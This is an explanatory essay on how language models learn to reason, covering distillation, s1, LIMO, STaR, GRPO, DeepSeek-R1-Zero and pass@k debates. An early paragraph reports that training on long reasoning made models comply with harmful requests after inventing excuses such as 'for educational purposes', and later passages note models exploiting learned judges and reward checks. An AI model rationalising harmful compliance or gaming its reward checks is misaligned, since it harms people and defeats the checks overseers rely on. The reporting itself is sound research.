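These results also suggest that mistakes rarely ruin a solution. If 0.1% of tokens contained an error that did, a text of 5,000 tokens would avoid such errors less than 1% of the time. Some of the demonstrations were many thousands of tokens long, yet the student that learned from them solved two-thirds of the AIME questions. The long demonstrations include checking and backtracking, so they show the student what to do after a mistake, which finished solutions rarely do.

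Training on long reasoning also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, often after generating excuses such as "for educational purposes". Such excuses appeared in 67.3% of responses to harmful requests, compared with 31.0% after training on the neat solutions and 6.3% for the base model. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to persist through obstacles, including its own tendency to refuse.

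### A thousand examples

Two projects from early 2025 found that far fewer demonstrations can be enough. For *s1*, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues selected 1,000 difficult and varied questions with reasoning written by Google's Gemini. Fine-tuning on these raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on AIME 2024 from 26.7% to 50.0%. The score rose to 56.7% when the researchers made the model keep reasoning past the point where it would have stopped. Training on the full pool of 59,000 examples gave 53.3%, one question better than the selected thousand's 50.0%. The selection mattered, since training on a random thousand gave 36.7%.

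In *LIMO*, Yixin Ye and colleagues trained a model on 817 examples, and it scored 57.1%. They argue that a model that learned enough mathematics in pretraining needs only a few good examples of how to use it. As evidence, they trained an older Qwen model of the same size, but with weaker pretraining, on the same examples, and it scored only about 10%.

Countdown, the number game in the table, supports this argument. The player combines a few given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. The demonstrations contain plenty of trial and error but no geometry, algebra or number theory. Training on them still nearly tripled the model's AIME score, so the mathematical knowledge must have come from earlier training. InternLM2.5-20B, a larger model with weaker reasoning at the start, rose only from 1.7% to 2.3% after the same training. Ren and colleagues also found that the smallest Qwen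 model they tried, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or nothing from the long maths reasoning and mostly learned to write at length, which looks a lot like what happened with the ChatGPT copies of 2023.

A small set of examples can teach a model to search and check while it draws on knowledge it already has. However, the model's earlier training data may have included a great deal of worked reasoning, and a thousand later examples may simply prompt it to use what it learned from those earlier demonstrations.

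### Wrong answers that teach

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found that Google's small Gemma-2-2B model scored higher after training on a stronger model's solutions than after training on correct solutions written by people, even when the stronger model's final answers were wrong. On competition maths, it scored 17% after training on human solutions, 19% after training on model-written solutions with wrong answers, and 23% after training on model-written solutions with right answers. On school-level word problems, the scores were 29%, 40% and 38% respectively. Training on human solutions did little for competition maths, since the model also scored 17% before this training when its prompt included four worked examples.

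The researchers offered two hypotheses. One is that model-written text is easier to learn from because it is closer to what the student would write. To test this, they had the stronger model paraphrase the human solutions without adding new details. Training on the paraphrases instead of the originals raised the small model's score from 17% to 20%. A larger Gemma model's score rose from 30% to 37%, higher than the 34% it reached with the stronger model's own correct solutions.

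The other is that a solution with a wrong answer can still contain many good steps. To test this, they mixed correct model-written solutions with deliberately hopeless ones, full of invented formulas and false lemmas. The small model scored 18% when 25% of the solutions were hopeless, 14% when half were, and 8% when all were, which is below the 12% it managed with no training or worked examples.

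That last result limits the first hypothesis, because the hopeless solutions made the student worse even though, by the researchers' measure, they were about as close to its own writing as the good ones. The paraphrases are also hard to interpret, because they were only about 3% more predictable to the student than the originals, and the stronger model may have made the steps clearer as well as more familiar.

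A correct final answer did not reliably indicate correct reasoning. On a problem about how many ways a student could choose four courses, one model-written solution counted some combinations twice and missed others, but still reached the correct answer of 9. Of the ten correct-answer solutions that the researchers read closely, four had fundamentally flawed reasoning. Correct answers still matter on some tasks. In Countdown, the small model scored 36% after training on right answers and 16% after training on wrong ones.

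A faithful record of expert reasoning may need to be rewritten before a model can learn much from it. The experiment's human texts were finished solutions, which usually leave out some of the thinking behind them, so the results don't show that model-written reasoning is better than experts' actual thinking.

### Does copying teach rules or answers?

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case against copying. In one task, a model had to combine four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt included the new rule. Reinforcement learning (RL) raised the test score from 11.5% to 15.0%, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lowered it to 3.4%. In a navigation task, the model was trained with compass directions and tested with "left" and "right". The share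 of correct steps rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 1.3% with fine-tuning.

Reinforcement learning followed a round of fine-tuning on demonstrations, a version of what researchers call a cold start, so it didn't replace demonstrations entirely. In the card game, every run without this fine-tuning failed because the base model produced rambling text instead of answers in a usable form.

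Later work traces much of the difference to how the researchers set up the copying:

- Prompts: if kings are worth 10 in every training example, a model can lower its loss without ever reading the rule. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) varied the instructions and added chain-of-thought demonstrations. Fine-tuning then matched or beat reinforcement learning on its tests.
- Training time: after one pass through the long maths reasoning, Ren and colleagues also saw little benefit outside maths. With eight passes, scores in programming and science typically dipped and then rose well above the base model's.
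- Amount of data: Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes*, point out that reinforcement learning in their setup used eight attempts per question, while ordinary fine-tuning used one. When they fine-tuned on as many attempts as reinforcement learning had used, including about 98,000 with wrong answers, the two did about equally well on reasoning outside maths.

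The dispute continues for models that also process images. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) studies these models, still treats fine-tuning as the weaker method, and tries to close the gap by filtering the fine-tuning data.

Hou and colleagues' best mixture did better than reinforcement learning, but 90% of it came from the model that reinforcement learning had produced. Copying therefore passed on reasoning that another method had already found, as did distillation from R1. These experiments are good evidence that demonstrations can teach transferable reasoning, but copying still needs a source of demonstrations.

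### Is the expert a ceiling?

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that copying people can make a system competent at many things but is unlikely to make it better than people. Human data doesn't contain theorems and technologies that nobody has discovered yet, and a system that copies human thinking may also copy its mistakes. AlphaGo Zero's success at Go without training on human games fits their argument.

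In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued that a writer's ability doesn't limit the predictor's, because predicting text can take more skill than writing it. For example, a scientist can run an experiment and type the numerical result. To predict that number, a model would have to work out how the experiment went, which the scientist may have been unable to do without running it.

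I think this is right about the demand, but training may not meet it. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's puzzle, a small example, someone who knows the answer can easily write out the path, but a model has to look ahead to predict the first step. The models were still guessing that step after 200,000 examples.

Chess provides a clearer case of a model outperforming the people it copies. In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a model only on games by players rated up to 1000, which is weak club level. The model played at a rating of around 1500 when it nearly always chose the move to which it assigned the highest probability.

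This works like a vote. Suppose each player finds the best move 40% of the time and plays each of ten bad moves 6% of the time. The best move is still the most common one, so a model that always picks the most common move plays it every time. The improvement depends on the players making different mistakes. When the researchers trained the model on games by stronger players, whose mistakes varied less, it didn't surpass them.

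A model that copies expert reasoning can therefore surpass the individual experts it learned from. But voting helps least on problems where few experts have the needed insight. If Xiang and colleagues are right about how most contestants approached the windmill problem, a vote on how to begin would choose a dead end. Checking the finished proofs would instead identify the few contestants who solved it.

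## Learning from whether the final answer is right

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) applies the same kind of check to a model's own attempts. It needs only questions whose answers a program can check, not written reasoning.

### Keeping the attempts that worked

An early version for language models is the Self-Taught Reasoner, or STaR. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, started with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge called CommonsenseQA. One question asks where you put your grapes just before checking out (in the grocery cart). The method is a loop:

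1. Show the model ten questions with written reasoning, then have it write reasoning and an answer for each of 9,741 training questions.
2. Keep the attempts that chose the right answer.
3. Fine-tune the original model on them.
4. Let the new model attempt the questions again, and repeat until accuracy stops rising.

With only the ten examples in its prompt, GPT-J got 36.6% of the test questions right. Fine-tuning it to give answers without reasoning raised this to 60.0%. Using STaR instead raised it to 68.8%, although the method produced usable reasoning for only about 70% of the training questions.

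In the earlier notation, with reasoning $z$ and answer $y$, STaR roughly follows the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{(z,y)\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\mathbb{1}(y\text{ is right})\,\nabla\log p_\theta(z,y\mid x)\big].$$

Each attempt contributes the change to the model that would make that attempt more likely, multiplied by 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Failed attempts therefore contribute nothing, and training stalls once the model stops solving new questions.

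To get past this, Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the right answer as a hint for each question it had failed, had it write reasoning that led there, and removed the hint before training. This raised accuracy to 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3 model about 30 times larger. In a separate test, one round with hints raised accuracy on two-digit addition from under 1% to 32%. On school-level maths problems, hints raised accuracy only from 10.1% to 10.7%. Reasoning written from a known answer may also, like the windmill proof, start with a step that few people would think of without knowing the ending.

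The answer check also accepted bad reasoning. With five options, a guess is right 20% of the time, and some of the accepted reasoning merely asserted that the chosen option had the property in the question. Sampling more randomly to find more successes produced more right answers with wrong reasoning, and the model's written working for addition gradually became meaningless. The older GPT-2 model could not begin learning this way even on arithmetic.

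According to *AdaSTaR* (2025), several later versions draw more attempts per question and drop the hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator* describes a variant that works without an answer key. A model adds numbers step by step, and the next version is trained to give the same sums directly. After supervised training on numbers of up to six digits, the model progressed to adding 29-digit numbers this way.

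### Comparing attempts with each other

STaR throws failures away. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek's R1, also learns from them. For each question the model writes a group of $G$ attempts, which receive scores $r_1,\dots,r_G$. Each attempt then gets an "advantage", which is its score relative to the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

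Suppose 2 of 8 attempts are right, with a score of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right attempt gets $(1-0.25)/0.433=+1.73$, and each wrong one gets $(0-0.25)/0.433=-0.58$. Other groups of eight work out as follows:

| Right attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each right one | Advantage of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
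| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

A rare success or a rare failure changes the model strongly. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. This is common on hard problems. With 16 attempts per question, a model with a 1% success rate fails every attempt on 85% of questions, and one with a 0.1% success rate does so on 98%.

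The update then makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely, within limits. In the form that Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, give, training maximises the average over questions of

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(w_iA_i,\ \text{clip}(w_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big).$$

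Here $w_i$ is the attempt's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the version that generated it. The clip caps the benefit of changing that probability, so a single lucky attempt can't change the model too much. The last term penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

An older algorithm, PPO, uses a second network to predict the final score from the text so far, and compares each attempt with that prediction. The second network is usually about as large as the model itself. The longer version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that predicting the score is especially difficult for long reasoning, because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start. GRPO avoids the problem by comparing each attempt with the group's average score instead.

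### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Guo and colleagues applied GRPO to DeepSeek-V3 Base without first fine-tuning it on reasoning examples. They prompted the model to write its reasoning before its answer, but gave no advice on how to reason. A program awarded points for a correct answer and for following this format. The researchers avoided learned judges because they had seen models exploit them in long training runs.

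Training R1-Zero took 10,400 updates, each using 32 questions with 16 attempts per question. Its average score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and taking the most common answer among several attempts raised it to 86.7%. Both scores are far above the average for human competitors.

The attempts also grew much longer during training, and more of them contained checks and alternative approaches. In one example, an intermediate version was partway through solving an equation with nested square roots when it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back over the algebra from the start. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that counts of ten words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" rose five- to seven-fold. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between updates 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after update 8,000.

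The word counts are weaker evidence that the model checks its work than the scores are that it solves problems. Longer texts contain more of most words, and a model can write "wait" without finding a mistake. At update 8,200, the researchers also doubled the maximum length of an attempt, and both length and accuracy jumped. So the reward encouraged longer reasoning, but the limit the researchers chose also affected how long it became.

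R1-Zero was trained on a narrower range of mathematics than its scores might suggest. DeepSeek used maths questions whose answers were numbers, expressions or equations. It left out questions that ask for a proof, as the windmill problem does, because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct.

### Why the released model used demonstrations

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The model was also weak at tasks such as writing, which its training had not covered. DeepSeek therefore began training the released R1 with a cold start on thousands of reasoning examples.

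Those examples came mostly from R1-Zero. DeepSeek sampled R1-Zero's attempts at a varied set of questions and kept the readable ones with correct answers. People rewrote some of the reasoning in a natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the style as mainly a product decision, since users find first-person reasoning more engaging. It also warns that R1's vivid, human-sounding style mainly reflects DeepSeek's design choices.

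The scores at each stage show what the demonstrations contributed:

| Stage | AIME 2024 | Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | Following instructions (IF-Eval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 75.8% | 46.6% |
| R1 after the cold start | 59.0% | 66.1% | 71.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 70.7% | 72.0% |
| After fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 71.2% | 78.1% |
| Final R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 83.3% |

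The final R1 follows instructions much better than R1-Zero, but it is only slightly better on AIME and worse on graduate-level science. So R1-Zero did not need reasoning demonstrations after pretraining to reach right answers at this level, and adding them mainly made the model easier to use. But the cold start alone, which trained the same base model on a few thousand examples of R1-Zero's reasoning, brought it to 59.0% on AIME. The base model therefore learned from those examples much of what R1-Zero had gained from millions of attempts.

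### How far "without demonstrations" holds

DeepSeek added no reasoning demonstrations between pretraining and R1-Zero, but the pretraining data already contained some. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the base model had seen a large amount of mathematics and code, including "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". The data also unintentionally included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. The researchers say that this exposure lets the base model produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning can then identify and strengthen.

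The training was repeated on Qwen2-Math-7B to rule out copying from earlier reasoning models. Alibaba had released that model in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1. After the training, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version that Alibaba had trained to follow instructions. On AIME 2025, which came out after the model, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. The gain can't have come from text written by o1 or its successors, but it could still depend on human worked solutions, which had been on the web for decades.

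DeepSeek's early failures also suggest the starting model matters. Reinforcement learning brought no meaningful improvement on AIME to two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. The models began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. DeepSeek concluded that the method needs a large base model, but Qwen2-Math improved with only 7 billion parameters. What a model learned before reinforcement learning probably matters as well as its size.

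In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the pretraining text contains correct demonstrations, but only rarely. They think this is a reasonable way to view the internet, even for very hard tasks. Their test problem is to multiply a list of numbers, each +1 or −1. For −1, +1, +1, −1, +1, the answer is +1. Most training texts gave only the answer. A minority gave the running product after each number: −1, −1, −1, +1, +1.

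A small transformer (the type of network behind language models) was trained on millions of examples of multiplying 50 numbers, a quarter of which showed the running products. It still did no better than chance when it always chose its most probable next token. It had learned to do the long calculation correctly, but it usually skipped this and guessed. A few rounds of reinforcement learning on the final answer then raised its accuracy to 100%, and its typical response grew from 1 token to 50.

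Training on correct answers can make a model's responses longer, even though the reward doesn't depend on length, if long responses are right more often. Suppose the model writes a long response 25% of the time and is then always right, while its short responses are right half the time. Among 100 attempts, 25 long responses and about 37.5 short ones are correct, so 40% of the correct responses are long. After training on these, the model writes long responses 40% of the time. The odds of a long response double each round, so the share rises to 57% in the next round and 73% in the one after.

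Tsilivis and colleagues proved that, in a simplified version of this setting, the two-stage training learns the task efficiently unless the long demonstrations are exponentially rare in the number of inputs. The proof covers a series of linear models trained with a form of STaR. It uses a reward that checks the whole chain-of-thought, whereas rewarding a correct final answer was enough in the transformer experiment.

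If hard expert reasoning resembles this problem, answer-based training can turn a rare habit into a usual one, but it still depends on somebody having written the demonstrations. The theory assumes that they exist, so it can't tell us whether a model could manage without them. (Whether this kind of training can create reasoning that the base model lacked is a dispute of its own.)

### When the answer is enough

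*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect of problem difficulty. The model sees a shuffled list of arrows that form two separate chains of $n$ points. Given a starting point, it has to name the last point of that chain. It may write any number of points along the way, and the reward depends only on its final answer.

Following the arrows one by one is the efficient solution. A model could also wander back and forth along the correct chain, as long as it eventually reached the end, and earn almost the same reward. The researchers proved that training nevertheless leads to the efficient solution if enough of the examples are simple, meaning that they start within a fixed number of steps of the end. If a share $c$ of the examples are simple, the training time needed to make each step correct with probability at least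 $1-\varepsilon$ grows no faster than

$$\frac{n^2}{c\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

The trained model can then follow chains that start farther from the end than any it saw in training. If every training example starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes until it has trained for a time exponential in $n$.

This is because an untrained model sometimes jumps to the other chain or skips to a distant point, after which it is equally likely to finish at either end. If it has a 10% chance of doing this at each step, it gets through 3 steps without a jump 73% of the time, but through 100 steps only 0.003% of the time. On long chains, following the arrows slightly more often therefore makes almost no difference to the reward.

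The theorems cover a one-layer linear transformer, which is much simpler than a real language model. The transformer starts with a slight preference for following arrows forwards, and training adjusts only part of the network, using exact averages in place of sampled attempts. The positive result also excludes examples of medium difficulty, though the researchers think only their proof requires this, and their experiments worked with such examples included.

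Ran-Milo and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which they trained on systems of arithmetic equations, rewarding only correct answers in the required format. When every training problem was at level 15, the hardest, the model scored 52.9% on new problems of that level. It scored 96.2% after training on a mixture of levels 1 to 15, and 91.6% after training only on levels 1 to 10. Training on only very easy problems also failed. For expert work, a hard problem with a checkable answer may therefore not be enough. The model may also need easier problems that require the same steps, and these may not be available for a research question.

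Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, asked which individual steps this training encourages. Their answer is the "task-advantage ratio" of a step:

$$\rho=\frac{P(\text{right answer}\mid\text{the model takes the step})}{P(\text{right answer}\mid\text{the model does not take it})}.$$

Training makes the step more likely on average if $\rho$ is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. The earlier model simplifies 16/64 by dividing correctly (50% of the time), crossing out the sixes (20%) or dividing wrongly (30%). Correct division always gives the right answer, and the other two methods together give it 40% of the time, so its ratio is $1/0.4=2.5$. Crossing out the sixes also always gives the right answer here, and the other two methods give it 62.5% of the time, so its ratio is $1/0.625=1.6$. Training on this one question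 makes both more likely. If the training set has many fractions and crossing out works on only a tenth of them, its ratio falls to $0.1/0.625=0.16$, and training makes it less likely.

Barzilai and colleagues proved that training finds the correct sequence if, at every step, the correct choice has a ratio of at least $1+\alpha$ and every wrong choice has a ratio below 1. The number of updates needed grows roughly as the square of the number of steps times $1+1/\alpha$. The condition holds, for example, if each wrong step independently lowers the chance of a right answer. If the model recovers from any one wrong step 80% of the time, $\alpha$ is at least 0.25.

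Their hard case also involves multiplying +1s and −1s, but only a hidden subset of the numbers counts, and the model has to discover which. Any wrong subset gives the right answer half the time, so getting one more choice right doesn't improve accuracy until all the others are right too. With 50 numbers, $\alpha$ is about one in 560 trillion. Tsilivis and colleagues' model could multiply 50 numbers because some of its pretraining texts showed the steps. Their task had no hidden subset, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests how much even rare demonstrations can help.

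A poor base model can also lead training to the wrong solution. In a two-step example from the same paper, choosing option 1 twice is always right, choosing option 2 twice is right for half of the questions, and mixed choices are always wrong. Suppose the model picks option 1 with probability $p$ at each step. Starting with option 1 succeeds with probability $p$, and starting with option 2 succeeds with probability $(1-p)/2$, so option 1 is the better start only if $p$ is above one third. A model that starts above this threshold reaches 100% accuracy, and one that starts below it settles at 50%.

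These results assume the model already has every skill it needs and must learn only which one to use at each step. They also assume that the skills don't change during training, the number of steps is fixed, and the model learns only from successful attempts. Nobody has yet measured the ratio for the steps of a real expert's argument, and Barzilai and colleagues leave open whether anyone can measure or control it in real language models.

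### One score for thousands of tokens

In October 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy objected to this approach because a model may write thousands of tokens and get back a single score, which is very little information for so much work. The score also applies to the whole attempt, so training reinforces a wrong step in a successful solution as much as the step that corrected it.

A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit of information, and less if the result was predictable. R1-Zero's training used 10,400 updates with 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts, so all of the verdicts would fit in less than 0.7 megabytes. A demonstration, by contrast, gives the model something to learn from at every token.

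The reply to the second part is that GRPO doesn't judge an attempt in isolation. Take the group of eight again, with two right attempts at +1.73 and six wrong ones at −0.58:

- A useless detour appears in one right attempt and three wrong ones, which is half of each. Its total push is $1.73-3\times0.58$, or about zero.
- A helpful step appears in both right attempts and one wrong one. Its total is $2\times1.73-0.58=+2.9$.
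- A harmful step appears in one right attempt and five wrong ones. Its total is $1.73-5\times0.58$, or about −1.2.

The wrong turn gets credit in the attempt that succeeded but loses it in the attempts that failed. This illustrates the task-advantage ratio on a small sample. Barzilai and colleagues also cite a theoretical result by Jia and colleagues (2025) that, in some settings, learning from outcomes is harder than learning from feedback on each step by at most a polynomial factor in the length of the reasoning.

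A wrong step may even deserve some credit if the model then corrects it, because this gives the model practice at recovering from mistakes.

The reply has three limits. In a single group, a useless detour can easily appear in both successful attempts by chance, so the method needs many groups to average out such coincidences. It also needs similar steps to recur across attempts, which is less likely in a long and unusual argument than in school algebra. More attempts also won't remove a bad step that raises the chance of passing the check, such as crossing out the sixes when the only question is to simplify 16/64. Scoring each step separately could help with all three, if somebody can judge the steps reliably.

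Averaging over millions of attempts is practical only when each check is quick. Comparing a number with an answer key takes almost no time, but testing a change to a large program can take much longer. Guo and colleagues say that slow evaluations kept them from using reinforcement learning extensively on software engineering, and that R1 improved little over DeepSeek's ordinary V3 model on those tasks. Physical tests, such as building a bracket and loading it until it breaks, allow far fewer attempts.

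## Whether answer-based training creates new reasoning or favours what was there

Training on answer checks raised R1-Zero's average score on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%. The score alone doesn't show whether the model learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or now solves nearly every time the problems it used to solve, say, one time in ten.

Answer-based training may only favour reasoning that the base model already produces occasionally. If so, training on expert results without records of expert thinking can't teach the model reasoning it never picked up from text.

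### Counting over many attempts

Researchers look for the difference with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

| Chance per attempt | At least one success in 16 | In 256 | In 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
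| 1% | 15% | 92% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 23% | 64% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2.5% | 10% |

Nobody knows $p$ in practice. Testers sample $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out how often a random $k$ of the $n$ would include a success:

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

One success in 1,024 attempts gives an estimate of 16/1,024, or 1.6%, for pass@16.

Training can miss a solution that the base model is able to produce. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who samples 1,024 attempts has a 64% chance of seeing a correct solution and concluding that the model can solve the problem. In GRPO training, a group of 16 attempts has only a 1.6% chance of containing a correct solution, and the model learns nothing from the problem when the whole group fails. If training returns to the problem 20 times with eight attempts each, and the chance of success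 stays the same, the probability that every attempt fails is $0.999^{160}$, or 85%.

Whether a solution counts as "present" in a base model depends on how many attempts the model gets, so a claim about what the model can do should state that number. A language model gives every possible token, and therefore every possible proof, some probability. Even a program that picked tokens at random from a list of 100,000 would write any particular 100-token proof once in $10^{500}$ attempts on average, and nobody would say that it knew the proof. The claim also depends on the sampling settings, since testers commonly discard the least likely tokens at each step, which rules out some solutions however many attempts the model gets.

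### The base model catches up

The dispute intensified in April 2025, when Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion for mathematics. They also tested models on programming and on maths problems with pictures.

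The trained models scored higher when each model got one attempt, but the untrained models overtook them as the number of attempts, $k$, grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and maths questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at $k=128$.

In a more controlled experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and kept 821 others for testing:

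| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Over the first 150 training steps, first-try accuracy (pass@1) rose substantially, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) barely fell. The trade-off looks much worse over the next 300 steps, when pass@1 on new problems rose by only 3 points and pass@256 fell by more than 4.

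The lists of solved problems fit the same account. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a batch of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and its starting model had solved 19 of those. In a check of only two problems, Yue and colleagues also found that the trained model's solutions were among the outputs the base model was likely to produce.

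They concluded that RLVR, as then practised, makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but adds no fundamentally new reasoning. However, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1's written reasoning scored well above its base model at every $k$ they tested, so in these experiments demonstrations added something that answer checks did not.

The training runs were short by the standards of the leading labs. A run of 450 steps, each with eight attempts at 128 problems, comes to about 460,000 attempts, compared with 5.3 million for R1-Zero. Yue and colleagues left open whether much larger runs would overtake the base model. But training their own model for more steps with the same method made it worse at $k=256$, so if larger runs do overtake the base model, length alone is probably not the reason.

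### Right answers from wrong reasoning

These comparisons count a problem as solved if at least one attempt ends in the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model with a 1% chance of guessing the right number on each attempt would almost certainly hit it at least once in 1,024 attempts. A base model whose guesses vary more than a trained model's would therefore get more credit when the number of attempts, $k$, is large.

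Xumeng Wen and colleagues made this objection in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2026). They counted an attempt as successful only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct, and used a language model to judge the reasoning. On this stricter measure, they found that RLVR did extend what models could solve.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated this problem. The curves also crossed in programming, where guessing hardly ever produces a program that passes all its tests. They also read the solutions to the hardest maths problems that each model had solved. On a set of school-level problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the trained model. So guessing doesn't fully explain the crossing,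 although six AIME problems are a very small sample.

One of the solutions they print as correct shows how much depends on the judge. The 900 residents of a town own various things: 195 own a diamond ring, 367 own golf clubs, 562 own a spade, and everyone owns a bag of candy hearts. Exactly 437 people own two of these things and 234 own three. How many own all four? The four totals add up to 2,024, and the answer $X$ satisfies

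$$900=2024-437-2\times234-3X,$$

which gives $X=73$. After two failed approaches, the base model set up this equation. But it wrote 1,924 instead of 2,024, and then added 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel exactly, and it answered 73. The plan is right and the arithmetic is wrong twice. A lenient judge would pass this solution and a strict one would fail it, so the stricter measure moves part of the dispute into the choice of judge.

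### Longer training and combined skills

Other replies changed the training. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained for much longer, on a wider mix of tasks, with measures to keep the model from drifting too quickly. It reported gains over a wide range of $k$, including on some problems that the base model failed at every attempt. Given how Yue and colleagues' model declined, the variety of tasks and the limits on drift may have mattered as much as the extra training time.

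*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Lifan Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether answer-based training can teach a model to combine skills. The researchers first taught a model individual functions, then rewarded it for correct answers to problems that applied one function to the result of another. The model could then also solve problems with deeper nesting than it had practised.

The starting model weakens this evidence because a large pretrained model's training text contains a great many examples of people combining operations. Answer-based training may therefore have strengthened an existing tendency to combine things. A cleaner test requires a model whose entire training text is known.

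### A language with 20 letters

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) describes such a test. A small transformer was trained on an artificial language of 20 letters, with no human text. Each rule of the language replaces a letter with a short string. For example, *a* can become *qs*, *q* can become *nd*, and *s* can become *iq*. Using a rule forwards expands a word, and using it backwards contracts the word. The pretraining text consisted of random chains of single steps in both directions, with no goal.

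Then came a task with a goal. The researchers started from one letter, expanded it several times, and gave the model the resulting word to reduce to the original letter. From *ndiq*, one solution takes three steps:

*ndiq* → *qiq* → *qs* → *a*

The reward was 1 if the output had the right format and ended with the right letter, and 0 otherwise. The check did not cover whether each step obeyed the rules, so an illegal jump to the right letter earned full reward.

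The model had to finish within 256 tokens. At level 1, a solution made of single steps just fits, and each higher level, up to level 5, adds one step beyond the limit. To solve these harder problems, the model has to combine steps. It could contract *nd* and *iq* together to go from *ndiq* to *qs*, which the researchers call a parallel contraction. Or it could use a "macro" that merges two successive steps, going directly from *qiq* to *a*. Both shortcuts are valid because a series of legal steps gives the same result, but the pretraining text contained only single steps.

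Before reinforcement learning, the model did poorly even with many attempts:

| Level (16 problems each) | pass@64 | pass@256 | pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 12.5% | 18.8% |
| 3 | 0% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 11.3% | 13.8% | 17.5% |

After training with GRPO, the model solved problems at levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts, even though its training had included only levels 1 to 3.

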